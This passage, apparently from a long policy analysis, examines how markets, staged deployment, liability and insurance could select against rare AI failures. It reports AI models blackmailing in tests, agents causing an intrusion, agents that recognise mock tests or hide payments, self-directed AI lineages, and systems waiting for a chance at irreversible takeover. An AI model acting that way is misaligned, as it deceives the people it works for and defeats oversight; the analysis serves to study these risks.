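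Developers can also train against the behaviour these tests expose. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on its blackmail test. Training on examples close to the test that showed only the model's good behaviour cut misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding the model's ethical reasoning to the examples cut it to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma, achieved the same reduction. This result is more encouraging because the conversations barely resembled the test. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained on close imitations of the test, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Lynch and colleagues note that suppressing that model's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 per cent.

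### Granting autonomy in steps

A developer can limit the harm from a jump in φ by giving autonomy to a few agents first. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 hours of independent work, and people need two weeks to recognise it and withdraw access. In those two weeks the fault will appear about 1,400 times if agents work a million hours a day, but only about 14 times if they work 10,000 hours a day.

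Each clean step also limits the expected number of failures in the next. After n clean hours, the earlier 3/n rule limits the rate to about 3/n failures an hour. If the next step is k times as long in total hours, the expected number of failures is at most about 3k, or 30 for a tenfold increase and 6 for a doubling. Going from 1,000 to a million hours takes three tenfold steps or ten doublings. At two weeks a step, the tenfold steps take 6 weeks and the doublings take 20. The median lead at the top of Epoch AI's index lasts about 7 weeks, so a developer who doubles each time may lose its lead before it finishes. A rival that takes bigger steps risks more failures.

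This arithmetic applies when the number of agents grows but their situations stay the same. If the developer also lets them spend money or work for a week at a time, earlier hours without incident are weak evidence about how they will act in the new situations. In Anthropic's study, no one could have predicted the blackmail from 1,600 peaceful runs of the scenario. Developers would learn more by changing one permission at a time, staging conflicts at each new level, and starting again with a small number of agents.

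Restricting users' access also does not control what agents do inside the developer's own systems. The Hugging Face intrusion came from agents in an evaluation, so OpenAI could not have contained it by restoring staff access in stages.

Once a monitor is in place, the steps can look more successful than they are, because a monitor can hide a disposition just as the filters discussed earlier do. But the record of its interventions still shows the disposition. A developer choosing among candidates for the next model would select against it by comparing how often the monitor had to stop each one, but might see no difference between them by counting only the incidents that got through.

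## Crises that strike every copy at once or cannot be undone

Granting autonomy in steps works against failures that happen one at a time. If a purchasing agent hides a payment at one company this month and at another next month, buyers can compare it with agents that refused to do so, and the developer can withdraw it before the fault affects most users. In a financial panic, every copy faces the crisis in the same week, so buyers and the developer have no early failures to act on.

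### What a shared shock costs

Suppose a disposition shows with probability p in each generation and costs its carriers a proportion s of their future spread when it does. If the failures are scattered, the φs rule gives a steady loss of ps. If they are shared, all the carriers lose the proportion s at once, and because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, the long-run cost is the one in the earlier condition for shared risk:

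−p ln(1 − s)

With p = 0.01 and s = 0.99, this cost is 0.046 a generation, compared with 0.0099 for scattered failures. The gap widens as s approaches 1, because the scattered cost cannot exceed p while the shared cost has no upper limit. Severe enough shocks can therefore impose a large cost however rare they are, provided that the shocks are shared and that systems without the disposition survive them.

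Shared shocks can take a long time to select against the disposition. Suppose it has a 1 per cent advantage in ordinary use, which almost exactly cancels its cost when shocks are scattered. When shocks are shared, it loses in the long run, with its log odds falling by an average of about 0.036 a generation. But there is a 61 per cent chance of no shock in 50 generations, or 25 years at two generations a year, and in that case its odds grow by 64 per cent over the period.

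| Generations | Chance of no shock | Odds multiplied by, if no shock | Odds multiplied by, with the median number of shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 1.6 | 1.6 (no shock) |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 | 0.027 (one shock) |
| 200 | 13% | 7.3 | 0.0007 (two shocks) |
| 500 | 0.7% | 145 | 0.00000001 (five shocks) |

After one shock, the disposition would need about 460 quiet generations to regain its former odds. Before the first shock, anyone watching the market sees a slightly better product slowly gaining ground. The average odds are also misleading. Across all possible histories, they are almost the same after 500 generations as at the start, but about 95 per cent of that average comes from the 0.7 per cent of histories without a shock.

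In a small market, chance may decide whether a disposition spreads before any shock can select against it. Among 20 competing systems, luck alone typically makes a disposition universal or extinct within 15 to 30 generations, whereas the first shock comes after 100 on average. By then, probably either every system has the disposition or none does, and if every system has it, there is no better rival to take over.

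### Good behaviour as insurance

Shared shocks could also favour good behaviour, if people help some systems recover and not others. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology develop this idea in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, circulated in November 2026.

In their model, each copy in a lineage is either aligned, meaning it serves people, or self-directed, meaning it spends all its resources on its own spread. Serving people uses a fraction c of the resources that would otherwise go to making more copies. In a fraction p of generations, a shock hits the whole lineage, such as a fault in its shared weights or the loss of its power supply. Copies then continue only if they are restored. Restoration by people yields h_H successors per restored copy, and the lineage may also have some ability to restore itself, which yields h_A. People restore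 an aligned copy with probability τ and a self-directed one with probability 1 − τ, so τ measures how accurately they target their help.

If a share f of the copies serve people, and a self-directed copy has m successors in a normal generation, the lineage's average growth in logarithms is

p ln[h_A + (1 − τ)h_H + f(2τ − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − fc)]

The first part is growth after a shock, which rises with f, and the second is growth in normal times, which falls with f. The share that gives the fastest growth is

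f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − τ)/(2τ − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2τ − 1)

or zero when this is negative, and one when it exceeds one. The term p/c is the value of good behaviour as insurance, so it rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the price of serving people. The next term subtracts the help that reaches self-directed copies by mistake. The last subtracts what the lineage can do for itself. Nothing in the model requires an AI system to understand this bargain or to plan for it.

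With a shock in one generation in fifty and a cost of 10 per cent, the formula gives these shares.

| Accuracy of people's targeting (τ) | Self-restoration relative to human help (h_A/h_H) | Share of aligned behaviour that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.4% |

Even if no system can recover alone, selection at these values favours aligned behaviour only when people correctly identify the systems that served them more than about 85.5 per cent of the time. Once systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can, selection favours no aligned behaviour, however accurate people are. Even if people identify systems perfectly and no system can recover alone, selection favours systems that serve people only a fifth of the time, which is far from safe.

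Lo and Zhao show that selection doesn't favour alignment merely because AI systems depend on a prosperous humanity. If one lineage maintains the power grid and people become richer and better at repairing machines, every lineage gains, including those that contributed nothing. Only the lineage that did the work spent effort on it, so it falls behind. When people restore aligned and self-directed copies equally often (τ = 0.5), the favoured share is zero, however much everyone benefits.

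Rewards in ordinary times can have a far larger effect than rescue after a shock. If people also give the copies they favour a bonus equal to a fraction B of normal spread, selection favours full alignment whenever (2τ − 1)B is at least c. With 95 per cent accuracy (τ = 0.95) and a cost of 10 per cent (c = 0.1), a bonus of about 11 per cent is enough, even if no shock ever happens.

### How the insurance lapses

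Lineages may instead invest in their own protection. With 95 per cent accuracy and h_H equal to 1, a unit of resources spent on serving people earns 9 units of extra recovery after a shock. If a unit spent on backup servers or self-repair earns more than 9, the best share of aligned behaviour drops straight to zero, because the lineage does better by putting all the resources it sets aside for protection into the option with the higher return.

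Growth in the number of copies can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies after a shock, each copy's share of the help shrinks as the total grows, and h_A/h_H rises until it crosses the threshold.

People may also stop choosing systems carefully. Checking how systems behave takes effort, but everyone benefits, so in the model people who check have fewer descendants and die out unless they keep enough of the benefit for themselves. This is slow compared with everything else in the model because it depends on human births. Checking would end much sooner at a company that stopped paying for audits because its competitors didn't pay for them.

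Human control doesn't make up for these losses. Penalties can favour systems that only appear aligned, as an earlier section described, and alignment produced by control fades once control ends. If serving people reduces a lineage's growth by 5 per cent per generation and no longer earns it any preference, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value over 50 AI generations.

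### Checking the model's assumptions

The insurance works because some copies in a lineage can serve people while others do not, which requires copies to choose independently. Copies that share weights and face the same situation will probably act alike, as suggested by the earlier experiments in which one model showed the same behaviour in nearly every run. Lo and Zhao model this case in an appendix, with all the copies in a lineage taking the same action in each generation. Selection then favours either complete alignment or none. At the values in the table, it favours complete alignment only if people are about 99.4 per cent accurate, up from 85.5, and only if systems can restore themselves less than 0.6 per cent as well as people can, down from 20 per cent. This is a serious weakness, since shared weights are also the reason for expecting shared shocks.

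The shocks in the model also occur regardless of how any system behaves. People reward a lineage for services it performs in every kind of generation, so the habits that spread are those that show in ordinary use. A purchasing agent could serve its company loyally for years, be restored after a power failure because of that service, and still hide a payment in a panic. The mechanism selects against dispositions that rarely show only if they accompany the everyday ones, and no one has measured that correlation.

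Even where selection favours good behaviour, it acts slowly. In simulations that began after a period of human control, the median time for a population to come close to its favoured share ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they lack data on how often shocks would destroy every unrestored copy. They drew 400,000 sets of parameter values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming no self-restoration and no rewards in ordinary times. Selection favoured enough alignment to stop human numbers from declining as AI became abundant in only 2.4 per cent of these sets. Adding a 20 per cent bonus in ordinary times raised the figure to 36.4 per cent. They warn against reading either number as a probability, but the difference supports their point that rescue after rare shocks is a weak incentive.

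### When the first failure is also the last

Every formula so far assumes that someone is left to choose. If the first expression of a disposition kills or permanently disempowers the people who would have penalized the system for it, the selection coefficient has no meaning. Until then, the disposition behaves like a trait with an ordinary benefit and no drawback. Afterwards, no market or developer is left to choose a successor in light of what happened.

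Daniel Ziegler, who worked on training AI for very high reliability, said in an interview that a really intelligent system with almost any influence on the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions if it wanted to (Filan 2022, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*). Good average performance would not protect against this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on risks from advanced AI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He and Nate Soares made the same case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot let a dangerous system fail and then train the fault away, because nobody would survive to do the training. Developers must therefore train systems in safe conditions and hope that the good behaviour carries over to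 dangerous conditions, which differ in ways that matter.

Standard methods of learning from trial and error have a related mathematical problem. They come with guarantees on regret, the gap between what a learner earns and what the best fixed choice would have earned. As *Online Learning 3* explains, this regret often grows in proportion to the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. For one standard algorithm that chooses among K options over T rounds, with outcomes spanning a range R, the average regret per round is at most

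R · √(ln K / 2T)

With ten options and R = 1, about 11,500 rounds bring this below 0.01. If one outcome is a million times worse than the ordinary ones, the same guarantee takes about 12 quadrillion rounds, and the learner may have caused that outcome many times before then.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a way round this in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). He assumes that people can recognise a catastrophe from a record of what a system saw and did, even when the record is invented. Developers can then train the system on imagined disasters before it acts in the world. In one version, a red team searches for inputs on which the current system would fail catastrophically, developers train the system to correct those failures, and the cycle repeats. Christiano thought this approach had serious problems and would not work on its own, though he hoped to combine it with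 others. The red-team version depends on the team thinking of the right disaster, a limitation it shares with staged testing.

*Online Learning 2* gives demanding conditions under which an agent can provably learn to avoid catastrophes. Training must be separate from real use so that failures in training do no harm, and a system able to escape its training simulation would break that condition. The designers must know which situations the system will meet. Their starting set of hypotheses about where the catastrophes lie must also contain some truth, which is hard to ensure for a danger nobody has seen.

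### Near misses

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts Yudkowsky's claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then, for example by studying small models that fail in the relevant ways. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates having to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn beforehand. Christiano sees more danger in institutions, since nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they build the next system. This is close to the claim that the necessary knowledge may exist without any selection on AI values.

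How much near misses help depends on how often a survivable failure comes first. Let x be the chance that a given expression of the disposition is irreversible, and y the chance that people recognise a survivable one and act on it. The chance that an effective warning comes before the catastrophe is

y(1 − x) / (y(1 − x) + x)

| Case | x | y | Chance of an effective warning first |
|---|---|---|---|
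| An accident behind three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten | 0.001 | 0.1 | 99% |
| The same accident, where people almost always dismiss the warnings | 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% |
| An accident behind a single such safeguard | 0.1 | 0.1 | 47% |
| A system that acts only when it is 90 per cent likely to succeed | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |

The first two rows support Christiano. Careless or clumsy failures should be common long before one gets through every safeguard, and the July intrusion at Hugging Face may have been an early warning, though staff let earlier signs pass. The last row supports Yudkowsky. A system that waits for a good opportunity produces few failed attempts for people to notice, so vigilance hardly helps.

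The formula also treats x as fixed, but x probably rises with ability. Weak systems cannot do anything irreversible, so all their failures are survivable and developers can study them. The main disagreement is over whether those lessons apply to stronger systems. A fault such as overstepping a task probably has similar causes in weak and strong systems, but a fault that depends on a system knowing it could win does not occur in systems too weak to win.

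It may also be possible to avoid ever reaching a critical try. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties the idea to the first point at which AI systems could disempower all humans if they tried. He considers a single system that could do this alone, systems that could do it together, and systems that never coordinate but all seek power in similar ways over a short or long period. He thinks developers could plausibly avoid ever putting one system in that position, and should try to. The uncoordinated cases are harder to avoid while capable agents work throughout the economy, and shared weights make them more likely, because copies with a common disposition can act alike without a plan.

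### Do survivors underestimate such risks?

People have never seen a catastrophe that killed everyone, and they could not have. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this biases estimates made from the historical record. They had natural hazards in mind, mainly asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Suppose a huge eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in each million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Among histories that contain survivors, the eruption happened in only

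0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

of them. The true rate is 5.5 times as high. The ratio rises without limit as survival becomes less likely, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly destroy humanity.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this (Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*). He accepts the calculation but says it answers the wrong question. It gives the record that survivors would expect if they knew the true rate. Survivors actually know the record and want the rate. If they count k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, and Q is the chance of surviving each eruption, the probability of that record for a true rate P is proportional to

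(PQ)ᵏ (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Q is only a constant factor, so it does not affect which value of P fits best. The best fit is k/n, the observed frequency, as it is for a coin.

This example compares true eruption rates of 1 in 11 and 1 in 2, given two eruptions in 22 periods and a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption.

| Evidence | Rate it favours | By a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 22 periods | 1 in 11 | 79,000 |
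| There were only two eruptions, given that life survived | 1 in 2 | 15 |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | 5,200 |

Thomas objects that the argument for a shadow uses the second row and neglects the first. He imagines Jill, a Martian whose people face no risk of extinction. When she reads the Earth's record, she has no reason to correct for her own survival, so she takes the observed frequency of eruptions at face value. Jack, on Earth, knows everything she does about the eruptions. They differ only in who they are, which Thomas argues is no evidence about volcanoes.

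The argument still relies on a contested principle. Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world hold that one's estimate should change if the number of people who will ever live depends on the eruptions. Thomas prefers to match beliefs to known chances in ordinary cases and to set aside the case of someone who has no idea who they are. He expects disagreement on this, but his arithmetic seems right, and anyone who still believes in the anthropic shadow has to defend one of those theories.

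Even if we reject the anthropic shadow, AI's record is too short to be very reassuring. Ten generations without an irreversible catastrophe are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance of up to 26 per cent in each generation. The volcano model also assumes a constant rate, but future AI systems will be more powerful than those ten generations, so their risk may differ.

Ordinary survivorship bias can still mislead buyers. In Thomas's example, a researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from their survival, but one who had picked the same people at random in their youth would learn a great deal. Suppose 20 purchasing agents each have a 5 per cent chance a year of a failure that gets them withdrawn. After ten years about 12 are still on sale, with 120 years of service between them and no failures, so a buyer who looks only at those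 would estimate a failure rate of zero. Including the withdrawn products gives about 8 failures in 160 years of service, which matches the true rate of 5 per cent a year.

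## Liability, insurance and warranties as a present price on rare failures

A company that buys a purchasing agent today pays nothing extra for a failure that may never happen while it owns the agent. Liability, insurance and warranties can turn that rare future loss into a cost that somebody pays every year. If the agent has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, the average loss is

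$10 billion × 1/10,000 = $1 million a year

An insurer that knew these odds and covered the whole loss would charge at least that much. Whoever paid the premium would have a reason to prefer a safer agent before anything went wrong.

A premium also grows with the harm a failure would do. In the earlier formulas, a one-in-10,000 failure puts a system at a disadvantage of at most 0.0001, however great the harm. If the developer sells $20 million of services a year and adds the $1 million premium to its prices, they rise by 5 per cent. If each 1 per cent rise loses it 1 per cent of its customers, the disadvantage is 0.05, which is 500 times the old maximum and enough to match the effect of chance in a market of 20 systems.

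However, selection acts only on differences between systems. If every agent carries the same $1 million premium, AI becomes more expensive, but the premium gives buyers no reason to choose one agent over another. For premiums to favor safer agents, insurers have to be able to tell which agents are more likely to fail.

### The judgment-proof problem

If the developer can pay only $1 billion, it will treat a $10 billion loss as a $1 billion one. Its expected cost is then $100,000 a year, and the people it harms bear the other $900,000. The market disadvantage drops to 0.005, well within the range where chance dominates.

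Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, used the example of an injurer with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Such people take on too many risky activities and take too little care over them. In his model, let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm. Society does best when the injurer chooses x to minimise

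x + p(x) · h

but an injurer whose assets y are less than h minimises x + p(x) · y.

Suppose that each $100,000 a year spent on extra testing cuts the remaining chance of the $10 billion failure by 63 per cent. A developer that had to pay the whole loss would spend about $230,000 a year and reduce the chance to one in 100,000. A developer with only $1 billion can lose no more than that. Its first dollar of testing would save one dollar of expected payments and every later dollar would save less, so it would spend nothing.

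Voluntary insurance does not solve this. If Shavell's injurer bought full cover, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses that he would otherwise leave to his victims. He may therefore rationally refuse it, and the law would have to make cover compulsory. Compulsory cover leads injurers in the model to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe care and charge accordingly. Otherwise, a fully insured injurer takes no care, because an accident costs him nothing. This is an extreme case of moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to be less careful.

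*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows how requiring insurance can strengthen the incentive to reduce risk. Someone with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm has a $100 incentive to cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. If they must buy $500,000 of cover and the insurer can see their precautions, the incentive is $500. However, some people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks cannot afford the premium, and small AI developers could be among them. The law could instead require a minimum level of assets, which keeps out more people but does not weaken the incentives of those it lets in.

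*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites empirical studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. It also cites a study of oil and gas drilling in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes.

### Weil's proposals

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, including some that nobody would survive to claim for. Weil wants to use liability to put a price on that harm. According to Harvard College's (2026) summary for a talk he gave there, his framework combines strict liability, compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

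Punitive damages are payments beyond the victim's loss. Weil would use them to charge for the catastrophe when a related but smaller failure reaches court. Suppose that the agent's fault also causes a $1 million loss in one year out of 100. The part of the catastrophe that the developer could never pay is $9 billion, or $900,000 a year on average. To collect that through the smaller cases, a court would add

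$900,000 / 0.01 = $90 million

to each one. The developer could afford this, and its expected cost would be back to about $1 million a year.

In a comment on his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that the prospect of punitive damages could lead firms to eliminate the warning failures without doing much about the catastrophe. In the example, a developer that trained away only the small failures would avoid the $90 million awards and leave the larger danger in place. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one. A court would then have to estimate the link between ordinary and catastrophic behaviour, which no one has yet measured.

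A court would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe. If it were one in 100,000, the right award would be $9 million, and if it were one in 1,000, $900 million. American law also restricts such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, but the award in the example is 90 times the compensation.

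Under strict liability, the injurer pays even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That is hard when the harm comes from a disposition nobody had seen, because the developer can show that it ran all the usual tests.

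Economic theory is less clear about which rule makes poor injurers more careful. In Shavell's model, negligence does, because someone who takes due care escapes liability completely, while under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite when care costs money instead of effort, since money spent on care is no longer available to pay victims. Trout notes that this effect matters less for improbable accidents. The advantage Shavell finds for negligence may be just as weak for AI, because it requires courts to know what due care would have been.

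Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the core problem that developers impose risks on other people. He says most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt either the catastrophic risks or the politics. But someone who accepts both could still doubt that a jury can price a catastrophe from one small case.

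### Liability law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects without proof of negligence. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Member states can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability, as the old directive allowed.

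Three of the directive's limits matter for rare failures. First, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data, so the directive would not cover a payment hidden from a company's board, though it might cover harm caused by an agent that cancelled an emergency call. Second, claims generally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Third, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. A disposition that no available test could reveal may therefore carry no liability. In 2025 the European Commission also abandoned a companion proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

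In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law and on how courts extend it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that a mother could bring product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, to the extent that the claims concerned the app's design. Two bills introduced in Congress that year take opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many claims over tools that professionals use, if the developers disclosed certain information about their models.

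Lawsuits are already putting a price on common failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that American consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140 per cent in a year. Many of the best-known cases concern what chatbots said in conversation. Lawsuits cannot price a failure that has not yet happened, so any price on dispositions that show only in the rarest situations has to be an estimate.

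### Underwriting without a loss history

Insurers usually estimate risk from past claims. Suppose an insurer has covered 100 AI developers for ten years without a catastrophic loss. If each developer had a one-in-10,000 chance of such a loss each year, the chance of this clean record would be about 90 per cent. But by the 3/n rule, the record is also compatible with an annual risk of 0.3 per cent per developer. For a $10 billion loss, the fair annual premium would be $1 million at the lower risk and $30 million at the higher one.

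The claims record also goes out of date. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, so insurers' models built on old claims will always lag behind. An annual policy may also outlast the system it covers. GPT-5.5, for example, spent only 25 weeks in ChatGPT. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers rely instead on technical tests, including realistic trials of the agent's work, deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and feeding one agent's corrupted output to others to see whether the damage spreads.

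Tests would let insurers observe the developer's care, as Shavell's model requires, but only in situations that the testers think to stage. Trout and colleagues have a commercial interest in this approach, since the lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers. Their report includes the company's analysis of public data, which suggests that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while the worst single losses appear to have grown. One would expect this pattern if developers were removing common faults and leaving rare ones, but the agents' growing abilities and responsibilities would also explain the larger losses, and Trout and colleagues call the data noisy.

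Losses that hit many customers at once are harder still to insure. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a one-in-10,000 chance a year of a $1 million loss. The expected total is $1 million a year whether or not the losses are connected, but an insurer needs much larger reserves if they are.

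| | Separate failures | One shared model that fails everywhere at once |
|---|---|---|
| Typical year | About one claim | No claims |
| Worst case to prepare for | Ten claims | 10,000 claims |
| Reserves needed | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly cost of holding reserves, at 5 per cent | $500,000 | $500 million |
| Premium for each company | $150 | $50,100 |

Few companies would pay $50,100 to cover an expected loss of $100, so insurers prefer to leave shared failures out. Trout and colleagues consider this the most workable approach for now, and suggest excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model. An insurer that followed this advice would base premiums on the filters, permissions and human checks around a company's purchasing agent, but not on the model's disposition to hide payments. The company would therefore save nothing on its premium by switching to a model without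 that disposition.

### Exclusions and AI policies in 2026

Until recently, most AI losses fell under policies that did not mention AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published three optional AI exclusions for commercial general liability, the basic policy that covers businesses against claims by others. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) and the National Law Review describe these exclusions.

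| Exclusion | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

Insurers were quick to file generative-AI exclusions for these policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 filed across 49 states by mid-2026. Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it, so the number of policies that contain one may be quite different.

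None of the three forms applies to the hidden payment, which injures nobody physically and damages no property. The company would look to its directors' or professional liability policy. For those policies, the insurer Berkley has introduced a much broader "absolute" exclusion, which rules out claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. The National Law Review notes that such broad wording could backfire, because courts read ambiguous exclusions against the insurer, and a policyholder could argue that a definition of AI that includes predictive text is ambiguous.

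Whether these exclusions remove the price signal depends on what they replace. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers with $20 million in assets each, and 1,000 of them use an agent with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 million of harm to others.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost to a customer of choosing this agent over a safe one | Expected yearly loss left to victims |
|---|---|---|
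| Silent cover, same premium for everyone | About zero | None |
| Exclusion, no other cover | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| AI policy limited to $50 million, priced by risk | $7,000 | $3,000 |
| AI policy for the full $100 million, priced by risk | $10,000 | None |

Under silent cover, each of the 10,000 customers pays about $1,000 a year towards the losses, including the 9,000 who don't use the agent, so nobody gains by choosing a safer one. An exclusion moves part of the cost to the companies that chose the agent and leaves the rest with victims, without removing a useful price. But a company can respond to a $2,000 cost only if it knows about it, and individual buyers are poorly placed to estimate a one-in-10,000 risk. Some do not know they have lost cover, according to Erin Kenneally, an underwriting specialist interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). Her company sells data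 to underwriters, so she gains if insurers start pricing AI.

Exclusions also leave the loss with the buyer, who can choose between agents but can't change a model's disposition as the developer can. A buyer who tries to recover the loss from the supplier may find that the contract limits the supplier's liability.

Insurers have also begun to sell cover made for AI. Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized American businesses, has announced a policy that will cover agents that exceed their authority, act without required approval or misdirect transactions, starting in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. This comes closer to covering the hidden payment than any of the older policies. Bloomberg Law warns that other AI policies cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, or exclude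 "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, an exclusion that could rule out almost any language model.

The cover on offer is also small compared with the worst losses. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. For the $10 billion failure, such a policy would have an expected cost of $5,000 a year, half of one per cent of the full price. The chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo told the newspaper that the largest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. Some in the industry want the US government to cover the largest losses. That would make cover available, but unless the government charged developers according to risk, taxpayers would take on the $900,000 a year in expected losses that the judgment-proof developer ignores.

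### When a warranty reveals quality

A warranty puts the price on the seller, who may know more about the product than any insurer does. Suppose one vendor's agent places a seriously wrong order in one contract in 100 and a rival's in one in ten. If each vendor promises $10,000 for such an error, the promise costs the first vendor $100 a contract and the second $1,000. Buyers who will pay $500 more for a guaranteed agent make the promise profitable for the reliable vendor alone, so the warranty tells them which agent is better. In general, let W be the payment, p₁ and p₂ the failure rates of the better and worse products, and R the extra that buyers will pay. The warranty separates the two when

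p₁ · W < R < p₂ · W

Suppose two vendors each promise to cover a $10 billion failure, which has a one-in-a-million chance per year with the better agent and a one-in-10,000 chance with the worse. If they could pay in full, the promise would have an expected cost of $10,000 a year for the better agent's vendor and $1 million for the other. If each vendor has only $10 million, those costs fall to $10 and $1,000. Both vendors would then gain by offering a warranty that brings in even $5,000 of extra profit a year, so buyers couldn't use it to tell which agent is safer.

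Disputes weaken the signal in the same way. If a vendor can blame the customer's settings in nine cases out of ten, the worse agent's warranty costs the vendor $100 a year instead of $1,000. A warranty also reflects only what the vendor knows. A developer that has never seen its agent hide a payment will offer the guarantee sincerely, whether or not the agent would hide one.

Vendors could avoid several of these problems by guaranteeing behaviour in staged tests. A vendor might promise $100,000 to any customer who gets the agent to hide a payment during a mock request. If the worse agent hides the payment in one trial in ten, ten trials by one customer would cost its vendor $100,000 on average. Failures would then be frequent, cheap to prove and small enough for the vendor to pay for. The guarantee would still miss crises that nobody thinks to stage and agents that recognise a mock request.

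Outsiders can also vouch for a product. Trout argues that insurers' certifications are credible because an insurer loses money if it certifies something dangerous. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and they required its mark as a condition of cover long before electrical codes required approved equipment.

### Has pricing changed safety in other industries?

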